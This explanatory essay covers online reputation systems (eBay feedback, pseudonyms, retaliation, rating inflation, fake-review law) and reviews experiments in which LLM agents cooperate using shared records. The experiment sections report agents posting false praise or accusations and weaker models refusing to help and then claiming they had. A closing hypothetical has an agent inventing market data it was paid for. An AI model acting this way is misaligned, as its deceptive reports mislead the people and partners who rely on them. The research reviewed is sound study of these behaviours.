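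*The Interplay between Competition and Feedback in Online Trading Networks* (2007) points out that the gap between partners and strangers contradicts the usual theory of reputation. A buyer who can see how a seller treated someone else has the same information as one who remembers how he treated her, and she can respond in the same way. Bolton and colleagues describe the gap as a kind of public goods problem. A buyer who takes a chance on an unproven seller produces information that is useful to whoever meets him next. She benefits from it herself if she will meet him again, but among strangers the benefit goes to other buyers. In later experiments, competition between sellers removed most of the partners' advantage.

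### Losses that fall on other sellers

A buyer who loses money to a dishonest seller may stop using the platform, which hurts honest sellers too. If she would have made 20 more purchases, each worth $2 in profit to some seller, her leaving costs sellers $40 in total. The dishonest seller would have made few of those sales, so he has little reason to care, and a bad rating costs him only the profit from customers he loses himself.

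The platform has a reason to care, because it earns money from every seller's trade. But Resnick and Zeckhauser note that showing more complaints might not help the platform. Buyers could tell sellers apart more easily, but they might also lose faith in eBay as a safe place to shop.

Resnick and Zeckhauser also consider whether a few cheats could ruin the market. If complaints were as rare as in their example, someone who cheated in half of his sales could collect about 30 positive ratings before his first negative one. His success would attract more cheats, and buyers would grow less satisfied. Resnick and Zeckhauser saw no such decline on eBay. Stoning may be one reason, since it would shorten the time a cheat could keep selling after the first complaint. They think it also helps that new sellers have to accept fewer sales or lower prices until they build up a record, which is not worthwhile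 for someone who expects to lose that record soon.

### Why newcomers must pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001) prove in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that where people can change their names freely, a large community can't sustain cooperation without some cost of this kind.

Let V be what an established trader can expect from all his deals from the next period on, and N what a newcomer can expect. A trader who is honest earns 1 now and keeps his good name. If he cheats, he earns 1+g now and can return as a newcomer, whatever penalty the community has attached to his old name. Honesty is at least as good when

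1 + δV ≥ 1 + g + δN, or V − N ≥ g/δ.

If people treated newcomers as well as they treat established traders, V and N would be equal and everyone would cheat.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, g and ℓ are both 1. After each period, a fixed share α of traders leaves for good and the same number of new traders arrive. The chance of staying, 1−α, replaces δ. Everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, simple punishments keep everyone honest as long as α is at most one half.

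If new names are free, traders can follow a "pay your dues" rule. Established traders are honest with each other, and so are newcomers. When an established trader meets a newcomer, the newcomer must be honest, and a public random draw determines whether the established trader cheats him. The newcomer counts as established from the next period. Anyone who breaks the rule does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

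Suppose a tenth of the traders leave in each period, so δ is 0.9, and an established trader cheats a newcomer with probability r. A newcomer meets an established trader 90 percent of the time and gets −1 instead of 1 if cheated, so his first deal is worth 1 − 1.8r on average. An established trader meets a newcomer 10 percent of the time and gains an extra 1 by cheating him, so his deal is worth 1 + 0.1r on average. The difference, 1.9r, must be at least g/δ, or 1.11, so r must be at least 0.58.

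Each time an established trader collects dues in this way, the two parties earn 1 between them instead of 2. The loss to the community grows with the number of newcomers:

| Share of traders replaced each period | Chance that an established trader cheats a newcomer | Average value of a newcomer's first deal | Average value of a deal across all traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | −0.005 | 0.995 |
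| 10% | 58% | −0.053 | 0.947 |
| 20% | 69% | −0.111 | 0.889 |

(The figures leave out mistakes and assume a very large community.)

Turning newcomers away would be more wasteful, because an established trader who refuses a newcomer also gives up his own profit of 1. If all established traders did this for one period in the example, V would exceed N by only 0.8. That is too little to deter cheating, so the refusals would have to last longer.

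Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than the dues in the table. If nobody made mistakes, traders could welcome newcomers and threaten to cheat everyone forever after a single offence. In a large community, mistakes would soon end this arrangement, as they would with contagion.

Newcomers' dues take many forms. Swanson made fewer sales, at lower prices, under his new identities. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic by mail, those without a reputation had to send their cards first and hope that the other person would reciprocate.

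### Entry fees and verified identity

A community could charge newcomers a fee for each name instead of letting established traders cheat them. In the example with α = 0.1, a fee worth 1.11 deals would deter cheating. If the community divides the fees among its members, nothing is wasted, and someone who stays for an average length of time gets the fee back. But people who plan to leave early lose money, and others may stay only to collect their share.

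Giving the money to charity solves these problems but creates another if some people are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a community where money matters a hundred times more to poor members than to rich ones. For each member, a lifetime of honest trade is worth 10 times the profit from one deal. A fee worth 1.11 times that profit to poor members stops them from cheating, and they can easily afford it. A fee that hurt rich members as much would cost poor members the equivalent of 111 times that profit, so none of them would join. Any fee that poor members are willing to pay leaves the rich free to cheat and return as often as they like.

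Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to give each person only one trusted name. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues a single certificate, which Friedman and Resnick call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. People can still trade under other names, but everyone cheats those who do. A newcomer with a certificate has committed to keeping his record, so others can trust him from his first deal. The punishment for cheating can also be brief, so an honest person does not lose everything through one mistake. Rich and poor face the same rule, because neither can buy a second trusted name.

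The intermediary does not need to know which name a person is using. The person creates a new name, disguises it mathematically, and sends it to the intermediary with proof of his identity. The intermediary checks that he has never had a certificate and signs the disguised name without being able to read it. The signature remains valid when the person removes the disguise. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which transfers the signature to a letter that the signer never sees. The intermediary could still guess the name if the person started using it at once, so the person should wait a while first.

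This system requires someone to verify each person's identity once, as fingerprints did for the lender in Malawi. eBay adopted a weaker check in October 1999, when it began requiring sellers to provide a credit card number or verify their identity in another way. It could then detect when someone registered again with the same card. Resnick and Zeckhauser concluded that this made returning under a new name harder but not impossible, so buyers still had some reason to distrust newcomers.

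## Distorted ratings and the redesign of feedback systems

An honest report on a seller is a public good because every later buyer can use it without paying the person who wrote it. Online marketplaces usually don't pay the writer either, whereas the law merchant's damages at least covered the cost of an appeal.

Writing a report takes only a minute or two, but a buyer may hesitate to write a critical one because the seller may give her a bad rating in return, or because she dislikes hurting someone who depends on his ratings for a living. Neither concern discourages sellers from writing or buying their own praise.

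One possible remedy for distorted ratings is to pay for reviews. In a randomised experiment, Airbnb, a site where people rent their homes to travellers, offered some guests a coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews yet. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports that the coupons produced more reviews, and more negative ones, but did not change the number of nights the listings sold or improve guests' stays. In a later summary, Fradkin suggests that the paid-for reviews, though more negative, tracked quality less closely than voluntary ones.

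### Retaliation

Until 2007, eBay published every rating as soon as a buyer or seller submitted it, so whoever rated second could base their rating on the first. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for signs that people did this in about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007.

About 70 percent of buyers and 70 percent of sellers left a rating. Both did so in 64 percent of sales, compared with the 49 percent expected if they had decided independently. Their ratings also agreed much more closely when the seller went second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Shared annoyance over a bad deal would not by itself explain why the order mattered so much. Sellers who complained did so a median of 0.8 days after a negative rating from the buyer, but 3 days after a positive one.

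Open retaliation was rare. Both sides complained in only about 1 percent of the sales that both rated. But even occasional retaliation could discourage honest reports, because later buyers could see in a seller's record that he had answered complaints with complaints. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of sales, yet two-thirds of the eBay users they sampled had a perfect record.

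They advised eBay on two remedies. The first was to hide each side's rating until both had rated or the deadline had passed. The second was to keep the old ratings but let buyers add a detailed rating that the seller could neither trace nor answer.

Both designs had drawbacks. Sellers often praised a satisfied buyer first to encourage her to rate them, which works less well if she can't see the praise. An unhappy buyer might still praise the seller publicly and complain only in the detailed rating, which could confuse newcomers.

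RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for jobs, had already adopted the first remedy in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings hardly changed. The lower correlation shows that people copied each other's ratings less, but not that the ratings became a better guide to quality.

Bolton and colleagues therefore compared the systems in a laboratory, where they could measure quality directly. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a good, and the seller then chose its quality, from 0 to 100 percent. The winning bidder paid automatically, so sellers had no honest reason to complain about buyers.

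| | Ratings visible at once | Ratings hidden until both sides have chosen | Detailed buyer rating added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest score at which it paid to trust a seller | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Increase in total gains from trade | – | 16% | 27% |

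Only the second increase is statistically significant. In all three systems, buyers praised perfect goods and complained about terrible ones, but they rated goods between those extremes more harshly under the two new systems.

eBay chose the detailed rating and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could now give the seller one to five stars on each of four points, such as the accuracy of his description. The seller saw only his averages, and only after ten ratings.

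Some buyers did hide their complaints. About 15 percent of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged one star still left a positive public rating, as did 30 percent of those whose ratings averaged two stars. They had good reason to, because sellers retaliated 46.8 percent of the time when buyers who gave one star also complained publicly, compared with 0.4 percent when the public rating was positive.

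The new ratings were thus more informative, but the old ones changed little. Most sellers still had a perfect public record under the old system, while very few averaged five stars under the new one. According to Bolton and colleagues, sellers with good detailed ratings became more likely to sell their goods and those with poor ones less likely, which suggests that buyers used the new information. But eBay kept the figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was. In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

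Before 2014, Airbnb also published each review immediately. It then tested the other remedy by hiding some reviews until both host and guest had submitted their reviews or two weeks had passed since checkout, as Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, found that this reduced retaliation and lowered ratings.

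The change at Airbnb also increased the number of reviews, whereas hiding ratings had reduced participation in the laboratory. The likely reason is curiosity, since Airbnb's users could see the other person's review sooner by writing their own. The students in the laboratory had no such incentive.

However, Fradkin writes that he and his colleagues could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. Retaliation may have distorted too few reviews to change which homes guests chose, or the remaining ratings may still have been too similar to tell hosts apart.

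### Inflation

A buyer who has nothing to fear from a seller may still not want to harm him. How much a rating harms him depends on the ratings other people usually give. Four stars out of five is a compliment if the average is 3.5 but looks like a complaint if the average is 4.8.

Suppose the third column of this table shows the ratings buyers would honestly give, but nobody wants to give a below-average rating for service that deserves at least three stars. Buyers first raise three-star sellers to four, which raises the average to 4.05. Four stars is now below average, so they give five to every seller who deserves at least three.

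| Stars the service deserves | Share of sales | Honest rating | Rating when the average is 3.85 | Rating when the average is 4.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 40% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 20% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 3.85 | 4.05 | 4.65 |

The average rating has risen by 0.8 stars although the service has not changed. Buyers can still recognise the worst tenth of sales, but a seller no longer gains anything by improving from three stars to five.

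Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings had risen substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could also explain this, especially if bad sellers had left. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), estimates that in one marketplace, lower standards accounted for at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise and more satisfied customers for some of the rest. (The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), goes too far when it says that greater satisfaction is not the reason.)

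The marketplace also introduced a private rating, which provides better evidence that raters lower their standards to avoid doing harm. Raters were candid while the ratings were private, but scores began to rise once they became public.

Private ratings can't work as a shared record. Filippas, Horton and Golden point out that ratings are effective because they can harm the seller, which is also why people inflate them. A platform could still act on private ratings itself. Holtz and Fradkin note in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms use ratings to help struggling users and remove bad ones. But if buyers learned that a low private rating could get a seller removed, they might become lenient again.

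The same drift could affect eBay's detailed ratings. These ratings protected buyers from retaliation, but buyers still knew that a one-star rating would lower the seller's average. Bolton and colleagues had data for only the first few months, which is too short a period to show whether the ratings drifted.

### Fabrication

A dishonest seller can also add false praise to his own record, which is easiest when the record is new and has few honest ratings. If ten honest buyers have given him three stars on average, he needs 30 fake five-star ratings to raise his average to 4.5. If a thousand honest buyers have given him the same average, he needs 3,000.

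Newcomers' dues deter cheating only if a cheat who returns as a newcomer loses at least g/δ. Fake reviews undermine this deterrent, because a cheat who can buy enough of them to pass for an established seller loses only what he pays for them. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, the dues no longer deter him if the reviews cost less than the profit on 1.11 honest deals.

Sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, paying them to buy a product and praise it. Because the reviewers do buy the product, Amazon can't catch them just by checking for a purchase. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected data on these groups by hand and then tracked the products' ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices on Amazon. They found paid reviews on many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings.

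Products whose sellers bought reviews showed a clear but short-lived rise in average rating and number of reviews. Their sales might have risen anyway, for example because the sellers also advertised more at the time. To isolate the effect of the bought reviews, He and colleagues used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy that sellers had not chosen. They concluded that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

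### Rules against fake reviews

Since 21 October 2024, a U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews. Legal Reader's *Fake Reviews Are Now a Federal Offense* says the ban covers reviews written by AI in the name of a nonexistent customer. The rule also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, as well as some ways of suppressing bad ones. The legal blog Inside Privacy gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. If a fake review earns a seller $100, a fine of that size would deter the seller even if the FTC caught only one fake in 500.

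That calculation assumes the seller can pay and the court imposes the maximum. TruHeight sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, and the FTC alleged that employees had written some of its reviews. *FTC Approves Final Order Against TruHeight for Deceptive and Unsubstantiated Advertising*, a press release on EIN Presswire, puts the judgment for all the company's alleged offences at $4 million. TruHeight and its owners had to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest.

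Enforcement began slowly. The FTC took its first public action under the rule in December 2025, when it sent ten warning letters. In 2026 the government sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. According to the FTC, the company had created thousands of listings for nonexistent repair firms and posted five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star reviews.

The rule also leaves gaps, as The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) explains. Its ban on fake reviews covers only those who write, create, buy or sell them. GovAssist, a passport service, allegedly advertised fabricated reviews on another site. The FTC's complaint did not identify who was responsible for them, so the agency had to rely on its general power to act against deception. Digital Forensics, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail, allegedly gave some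 customers refunds only if they signed agreements not to criticise it. The FTC described this as unlawful suppression, but the rule does not cover it.

AI makes false praise cheaper to write, but the FTC has become less willing to hold the makers of writing tools responsible. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of one such tool. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that the FTC found Rytr was not responsible for fake reviews, although the two had earlier agreed to a settlement. The saving from AI may matter less on Amazon than on sites where anyone can post, because sellers in the Facebook groups paid for a real purchase as well as the written review.

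### When the platform prefers praise

Airbnb tried a change that lowered its ratings, and eBay added ratings that were more critical than its old ones, even though complaints may put buyers off a marketplace. Both marketplaces can replace a bad seller with a better one. A shop that publishes reviews of its own products has more reason to hide complaints, because the shop itself bears the loss of every sale.

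In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations that it had deceived American customers. According to the complaint, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026), Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing words such as "comfy", but put one- to three-star reviews with similar wording through extra screening that could delay or block them. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews of items that customers had returned.

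Shein did not admit liability, and ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews* notes that a judge still has to approve the settlement. The allegations also concern late deliveries and the origin of Shein's cotton, so the payment does not measure what hiding reviews costs a company.

Such screening can change a rating considerably. If 80 buyers give a product five stars and 20 give it one, the average is 4.2. If the shop blocks half of the one-star reviews, the average rises to 4.6, although every review it publishes is genuine. Redesigning the rating form or protecting buyers from retaliation does not help, because the buyers have already written honest reports. A shopper can't see a review the shop never published, just as a trader at the fair could not see an unpaid judgment that a bribed judge had left out.

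## Experiments with AI agents that see each other's records

Human buyers often soften their complaints and seldom read past a seller's score. AI agents might write and read records differently. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by having AI agents play the games economists use to study people.

These agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The experimenter writes a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the model's goal. The model replies with its choice, and an ordinary program calculates the payoffs and writes the next prompt. The prompt is the model's only source of information about earlier rounds, so a shared record is just a few more lines of text in the prompt.

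*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an early study, tested agents in a game where they could give up resources so that others gained more. Each model played only against copies of itself, and agents saw only the latest round played by their partner and by that partner's earlier partners. In theory, nobody should cooperate in this game because it had a known end. A good reputation is useless in the last round, so there is no reason to protect it in the round before, and so on back to the start.

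### A record against three other arrangements

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared shared records with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and gave the choices neutral names such as A0 and A1, so that the models would be less likely to recognise a famous game.

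The models played the prisoner's dilemma, with g and ℓ both equal to 1, and three other games. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and whoever undercuts the other earns more. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

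With repetition, an agent kept the same partner and saw their last three rounds together. With a shared record, an agent met new partners and saw the outcomes of each one's last three rounds. A longer version of the record also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own previous rounds, and so on. The prompts gave an 80 percent chance of another round, so δ was 0.8.

The other two arrangements, mediation and contracts, did not rely on punishment by later partners. Under mediation, agents could let a mediator choose for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone had delegated and cheating otherwise. Under contracts, they agreed on payments that depended on what each agent did. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

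The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0 percent means everyone cheats and 100 percent means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Shared record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
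| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

With contracts and mediation, the experimenters' program carried out every payment and every mediator's plan. Merchants at a fair had no such guarantee, and traders who have one hardly need a record. Repetition is a fairer comparison with shared records, since it also depends on agents punishing each other.

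The shared record worked best in the trust game, where only one side gains by cheating an honest partner. Buyers and sellers on eBay are in the same position, and in theory a simple record is sufficient in this case. In the traveller's dilemma, the record worked no better than having no arrangement.

### Why the record did worse than repetition

In theory, the shared record should have been enough to deter cheating. An agent that cheats in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1. If later partners withhold cooperation for the three rounds that the offence stays visible, the agent loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 1.95. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under every arrangement in the table except the first. But universal cheating is also an equilibrium, and the proof cannot show which one the agents will reach.

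In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except Gemini cheated between 50 and 100 percent of the time when they knew that partners would change. Their new partners could then see that they had cheated. Agents cheated 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had cheated in the previous round.

A simple example shows why this does more damage when partners change. Suppose one of six agents always cheats, and the other five cheat anyone whose record shows any cheating. With fixed partners, cooperation fails in the five pairs that include the cheat, and the other ten pairs cooperate throughout. With changing partners, an agent who punishes the cheat gets a bad entry too, and her next partner punishes her. Bad entries then spread as fast as distrust did under the contagion strategy, but with a delay of one round. By the start of the fifth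 round, an average of 5.2 of the six agents have a bad entry.

Tewolde and colleagues speculate similarly, noting that a few uncooperative agents may spoil everyone's dealings and that every later partner has to judge a dispute correctly. They also used another model to sort the agents' stated reasons for their choices. With a shared record, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of decisions and did not mention returning good or bad treatment in kind.

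The gap between repetition and records is not peculiar to AI. The people in Duffy and Ochs's experiment, who faced the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, were also far more honest in fixed pairs than when they saw a new partner's last choice. The models cooperated more than these people in both conditions. (In this game, each cooperative choice adds one point to the pair's total, so the percentages in the table are also rates of cooperation, with early rounds counting for more.)

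### Longer histories and newer partners

The longer record helps to tell an offence from a deserved punishment. Tewolde and colleagues use it in their proof to label every agent good or bad, as in the biologists' rule of standing. But the proof assumes that agents can see the complete history, whereas agents in the experiment saw only three rounds. An agent could therefore see that someone had cheated a partner without being able to work out whether that partner deserved it.

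They suggest that the extra information, or their way of putting it into words, did more harm than good, and that models may handle long histories poorly. The evidence for harm is uneven, however. Nearly two-thirds of the longer record's average shortfall comes from the trust game. In further runs of the prisoner's dilemma, neither record was consistently better:

| Rounds shown | δ | Cooperation with the shared record | Cooperation with the longer record |
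|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 41% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 32% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 42% | 41% |

With the shared record, agents seem to cooperate less as δ rises, although a higher δ should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring may explain part of this. The experimenters ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later rounds less weight when δ was low. The first round gets about 30 percent of the weight when δ is 0.7, but only 10 to 13 percent when it is 0.9. If agents begin by cooperating and then lose trust in each other, a lower δ produces a higher score even if the agents behave the same way.

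An equally odd result is that agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Taken literally, this means that an agent would benefit from changing its name after every deal to get rid of its good record.

Partners had no history only in the first round, when every agent was new. By the time an agent met a partner that had just cooperated, it might have met several cheats, and the partner's two earlier entries might be bad. Comparing how agents treated partners with no history and partners that had just cooperated therefore mixes the effect of the record with the effect of experience. No agent joined late with an empty record, so the experiment cannot show whether agents would treat newcomers worse until they had built a good record.

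### Agents that write the record

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents write the record themselves, in a system called ALIGN. In the main game, a donor can give up 1 unit so that a recipient gains 5. The recipient then posts a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism, and everyone can read it from then on. Nobody else sees what the donor did, and no two agents meet twice.

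Agents take turns as donor and recipient. Let c be the cost of helping and b the benefit. If everybody helps, a donor pays c now, receives b next time, pays c again, and so on, which is worth

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1−δ²).

If a donor refuses to help and the recipient reports it truthfully, nobody helps the donor again and he gets 0. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when δ ≥ c/b, which is the boycott condition again in the biologists' symbols. With c = 1 and b = 5, δ must be at least 0.2, and the experimenters set it at 0.99.

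Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in groups of nine copies each. Each game lasted 36 rounds, so every pair met once and each agent was a donor four times. In some games, the researchers told the agents in the prompt that play would continue indefinitely, and in others that it would stop after 36 rounds. Zhu and colleagues class the last four models in the table as reasoning models.

| Model | No gossip, "indefinite" game: donors who helped | Gossip, "indefinite" game | Gossip, game of 36 rounds |
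|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Gossip made a large difference to every model in the "indefinite" game. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are rough because results varied widely between the five runs.

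The last two columns show the effect of what the prompt said about the ending, since both games actually stopped after 36 rounds. The reasoning models followed the theory almost exactly, whereas GPT-4o Mini kept helping when it had no selfish reason to. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives rather than inherently less cooperative.

The results varied more when two agents chose at the same time, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to cheat was no greater than in the first game, but average cooperation with gossip was 65 percent, down from 86 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 17 percent, down from 94 percent. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91 percent of the time even without gossip. In a third game, where agents invested money with each other, gossip raised the DeepSeek reasoning model's average investment from nothing to 70 percent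 of its funds, but Kimi K2 still invested nothing.

### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues tested whether gossip could protect a group by adding an agent that never helped and never posted. The others helped it less and less as complaints built up. The researchers then added two agents that never helped but praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the liars.

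Ordinary agents also posted false reports without being told to. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when he had refused. A Qwen agent accused a donor of refusing when he had helped, and urged everyone to withhold help from him. Most groups still kept cooperating.

The paper's explanation is that agents check gossip against their own experience. Because no pair meets twice, an agent can't learn much directly about its next partner this way, but it can identify liars. For example, it can recognize a false accusation against itself and discount the accuser's other posts.

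In another test, donors could post reports about themselves. Cooperation held up for most models, but weaker ones sometimes refused to help and then claimed they had. None of these tests let a liar return under a new name.

### Agents that can walk away

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which each agent keeps its own opinion of the others, made up of a short description and a score from −1 to 1. After dealing with another agent or hearing gossip about it, an agent updates its opinion and then decides whether to stay connected to that agent.

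Cooperation collapsed without RepuNet and survived with it in a prisoner's dilemma, a shared resource game and an investment game. Cooperative agents formed close clusters and cut off those that exploited them. The freedom to leave may have helped here, as it helped the Maghribis, because ending a connection does not look like cheating. Removing any one part of RepuNet reduced cooperation, which suggests that opinions and gossip also mattered.

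The agents preferred to pass on good news rather than bad. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, but it resembles the early ratings on eBay, which were almost all positive. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet included altruistic agents from the start, so its results are weaker evidence on whether a record can make selfish agents cooperate.

### Why the results differ

Records achieved modest cooperation in one of the 2026 studies and nearly complete cooperation in parts of the other. The games were very different, however:

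| | Tewolde and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Zhu and colleagues, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating, g | 1 | 0.25 |
| δ | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Group | Different models | Copies of one model |
| What a new partner sees | Choices in the last three rounds | All messages posted so far |
| Cooperation with the record | 36–41% | 60–100% |

The incentives alone could explain much of the gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat lost about twice as much from three rounds of exclusion as it gained by cheating. In the donation game, a donor that believes the prompt saves 1 unit by refusing to help but gives up future dealings worth about 200, so an agent can badly misjudge the others and still gain by helping.

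This may also explain why the two studies differ on the effect of patience. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with δ and collapsed when agents discounted the future heavily. Tewolde and colleagues varied δ only between 0.7 and 0.9, always above the 0.5 that a boycott requires, so a calculating agent had little reason to respond to the change.

The records also differed in how much interpretation they required. One listed past choices and left each agent to decide which were offences, while the other contained witnesses' verdicts, often with advice on how to treat the donor. When Zhu and colleagues replaced these messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt explained which was good, and several models did worse even with the explanation. The law merchant's single mark worked in theory because every trader knew what it meant and how to respond.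 Agents apparently need the same common understanding, whether from the rules or from the messages.

Copies of one model may reach that understanding more easily, since they are likely to interpret a message the same way. A mixed group may also include a less predictable model. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best choice but still chose partly at random, to "stay unpredictable".

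Finally, the prompts in the gossip study reminded agents about reputation, though they did not tell them to cooperate. With gossip, the prompt told the donor that the recipient would post a permanent message, which might affect how others treated the donor. Without gossip, the prompt stated that nobody else would observe the donor's choice. The large effect of gossip therefore comes partly from models responding to an explicit reminder, which a deployed agent may not receive.

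### From matrix games to deployed agents

In these games, the experimenters guarantee much of what a working record requires. Agents cannot change their names in the two 2026 studies, and every agent's prompt includes the record, so no agent can save money by not checking it. Recipients in the gossip study have to post a message. The experiments therefore cannot show how many deployed agents would report a cheat or consult a registry, which the coverage condition depends on.

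The prompts also state the payoff of each choice, but an agent that buys software for a company has to decide whether a faulty delivery was a fraud, a mistake or the result of its own unclear order. Two honest agents can disagree about this, and the simulations of standing suggest that such disagreements can destroy cooperation. A familiar game may also be unusually easy for models. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because the game is simple or because the models were trained on so much writing about it.

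A deployed agent acts for a user, under instructions from the company that runs it, and its developer may have trained it to deal fairly or to drive a hard bargain, so it does not simply maximise its own points. Its discount factor is also no longer specified in a prompt. An agent that exists for a single errand has no later deals of its own to protect, so a bad record can deter it only if it considers how the record will harm its user or operator.

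Competition could also change which agents are in the market. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models had earned the most, and cooperation rose to between 90 and 100 percent under repetition, mediation and contracts. They could not run this simulation for shared records, because an agent's earnings in that setting depend on the whole changing group rather than on a fixed match between two models. No one has yet tested whether competition would favour agents that respect a shared record or agents that exploit those that do.

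## Identity and registries for AI agents

In the experiments, every agent kept one name and one model throughout. But a company running a deployed agent can copy it, rename it, rewrite its prompt or move it to a newer model in an afternoon. A bad record deters cheating only if it stays with someone who minds having it, so it matters what the record is attached to.

A record about an AI agent could belong to the instance, the model version, the operator (the company or person running the agent), or the developer that trained the model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines the instance, the narrowest of these, as a model set up for a particular user, with its own memory, tools and history.

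### Who pays for a breach

Suppose a small company runs an agent that sells market data to other agents. The agent takes payment for figures on 500 firms but makes up the figures for 200 of them. A week later, the company switches the agent to a newer model from the same developer and rewrites its prompt.

| The record belongs to | Who loses business after the update | Could they have prevented the breach? |
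|---|---|---|
| The instance | Nobody, if the updated agent counts as a new instance | – |
| The model version | Other companies that still use the old model | No |
| The operator | The company | Yes, by checking the data or using a better prompt |
| The developer | The developer and all its customers | The developer partly, its other customers not at all |

A record attached to a single instance of an agent is the easiest to escape. If starting a new instance is free, each instance is a disposable pseudonym, and the company loses nothing by abandoning a bad record unless partners treat all new instances badly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent can also create copies and sub-agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each acts.

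Recording misconduct under an AI agent's model version mostly punishes companies that did nothing wrong. If 1,000 companies of equal size use the same version, the one that cheated bears only a thousandth of the lost business, and it can avoid even that by switching to a newer version. Such a record can still help buyers screen agents, since a model that invents figures for one company may do so for another.

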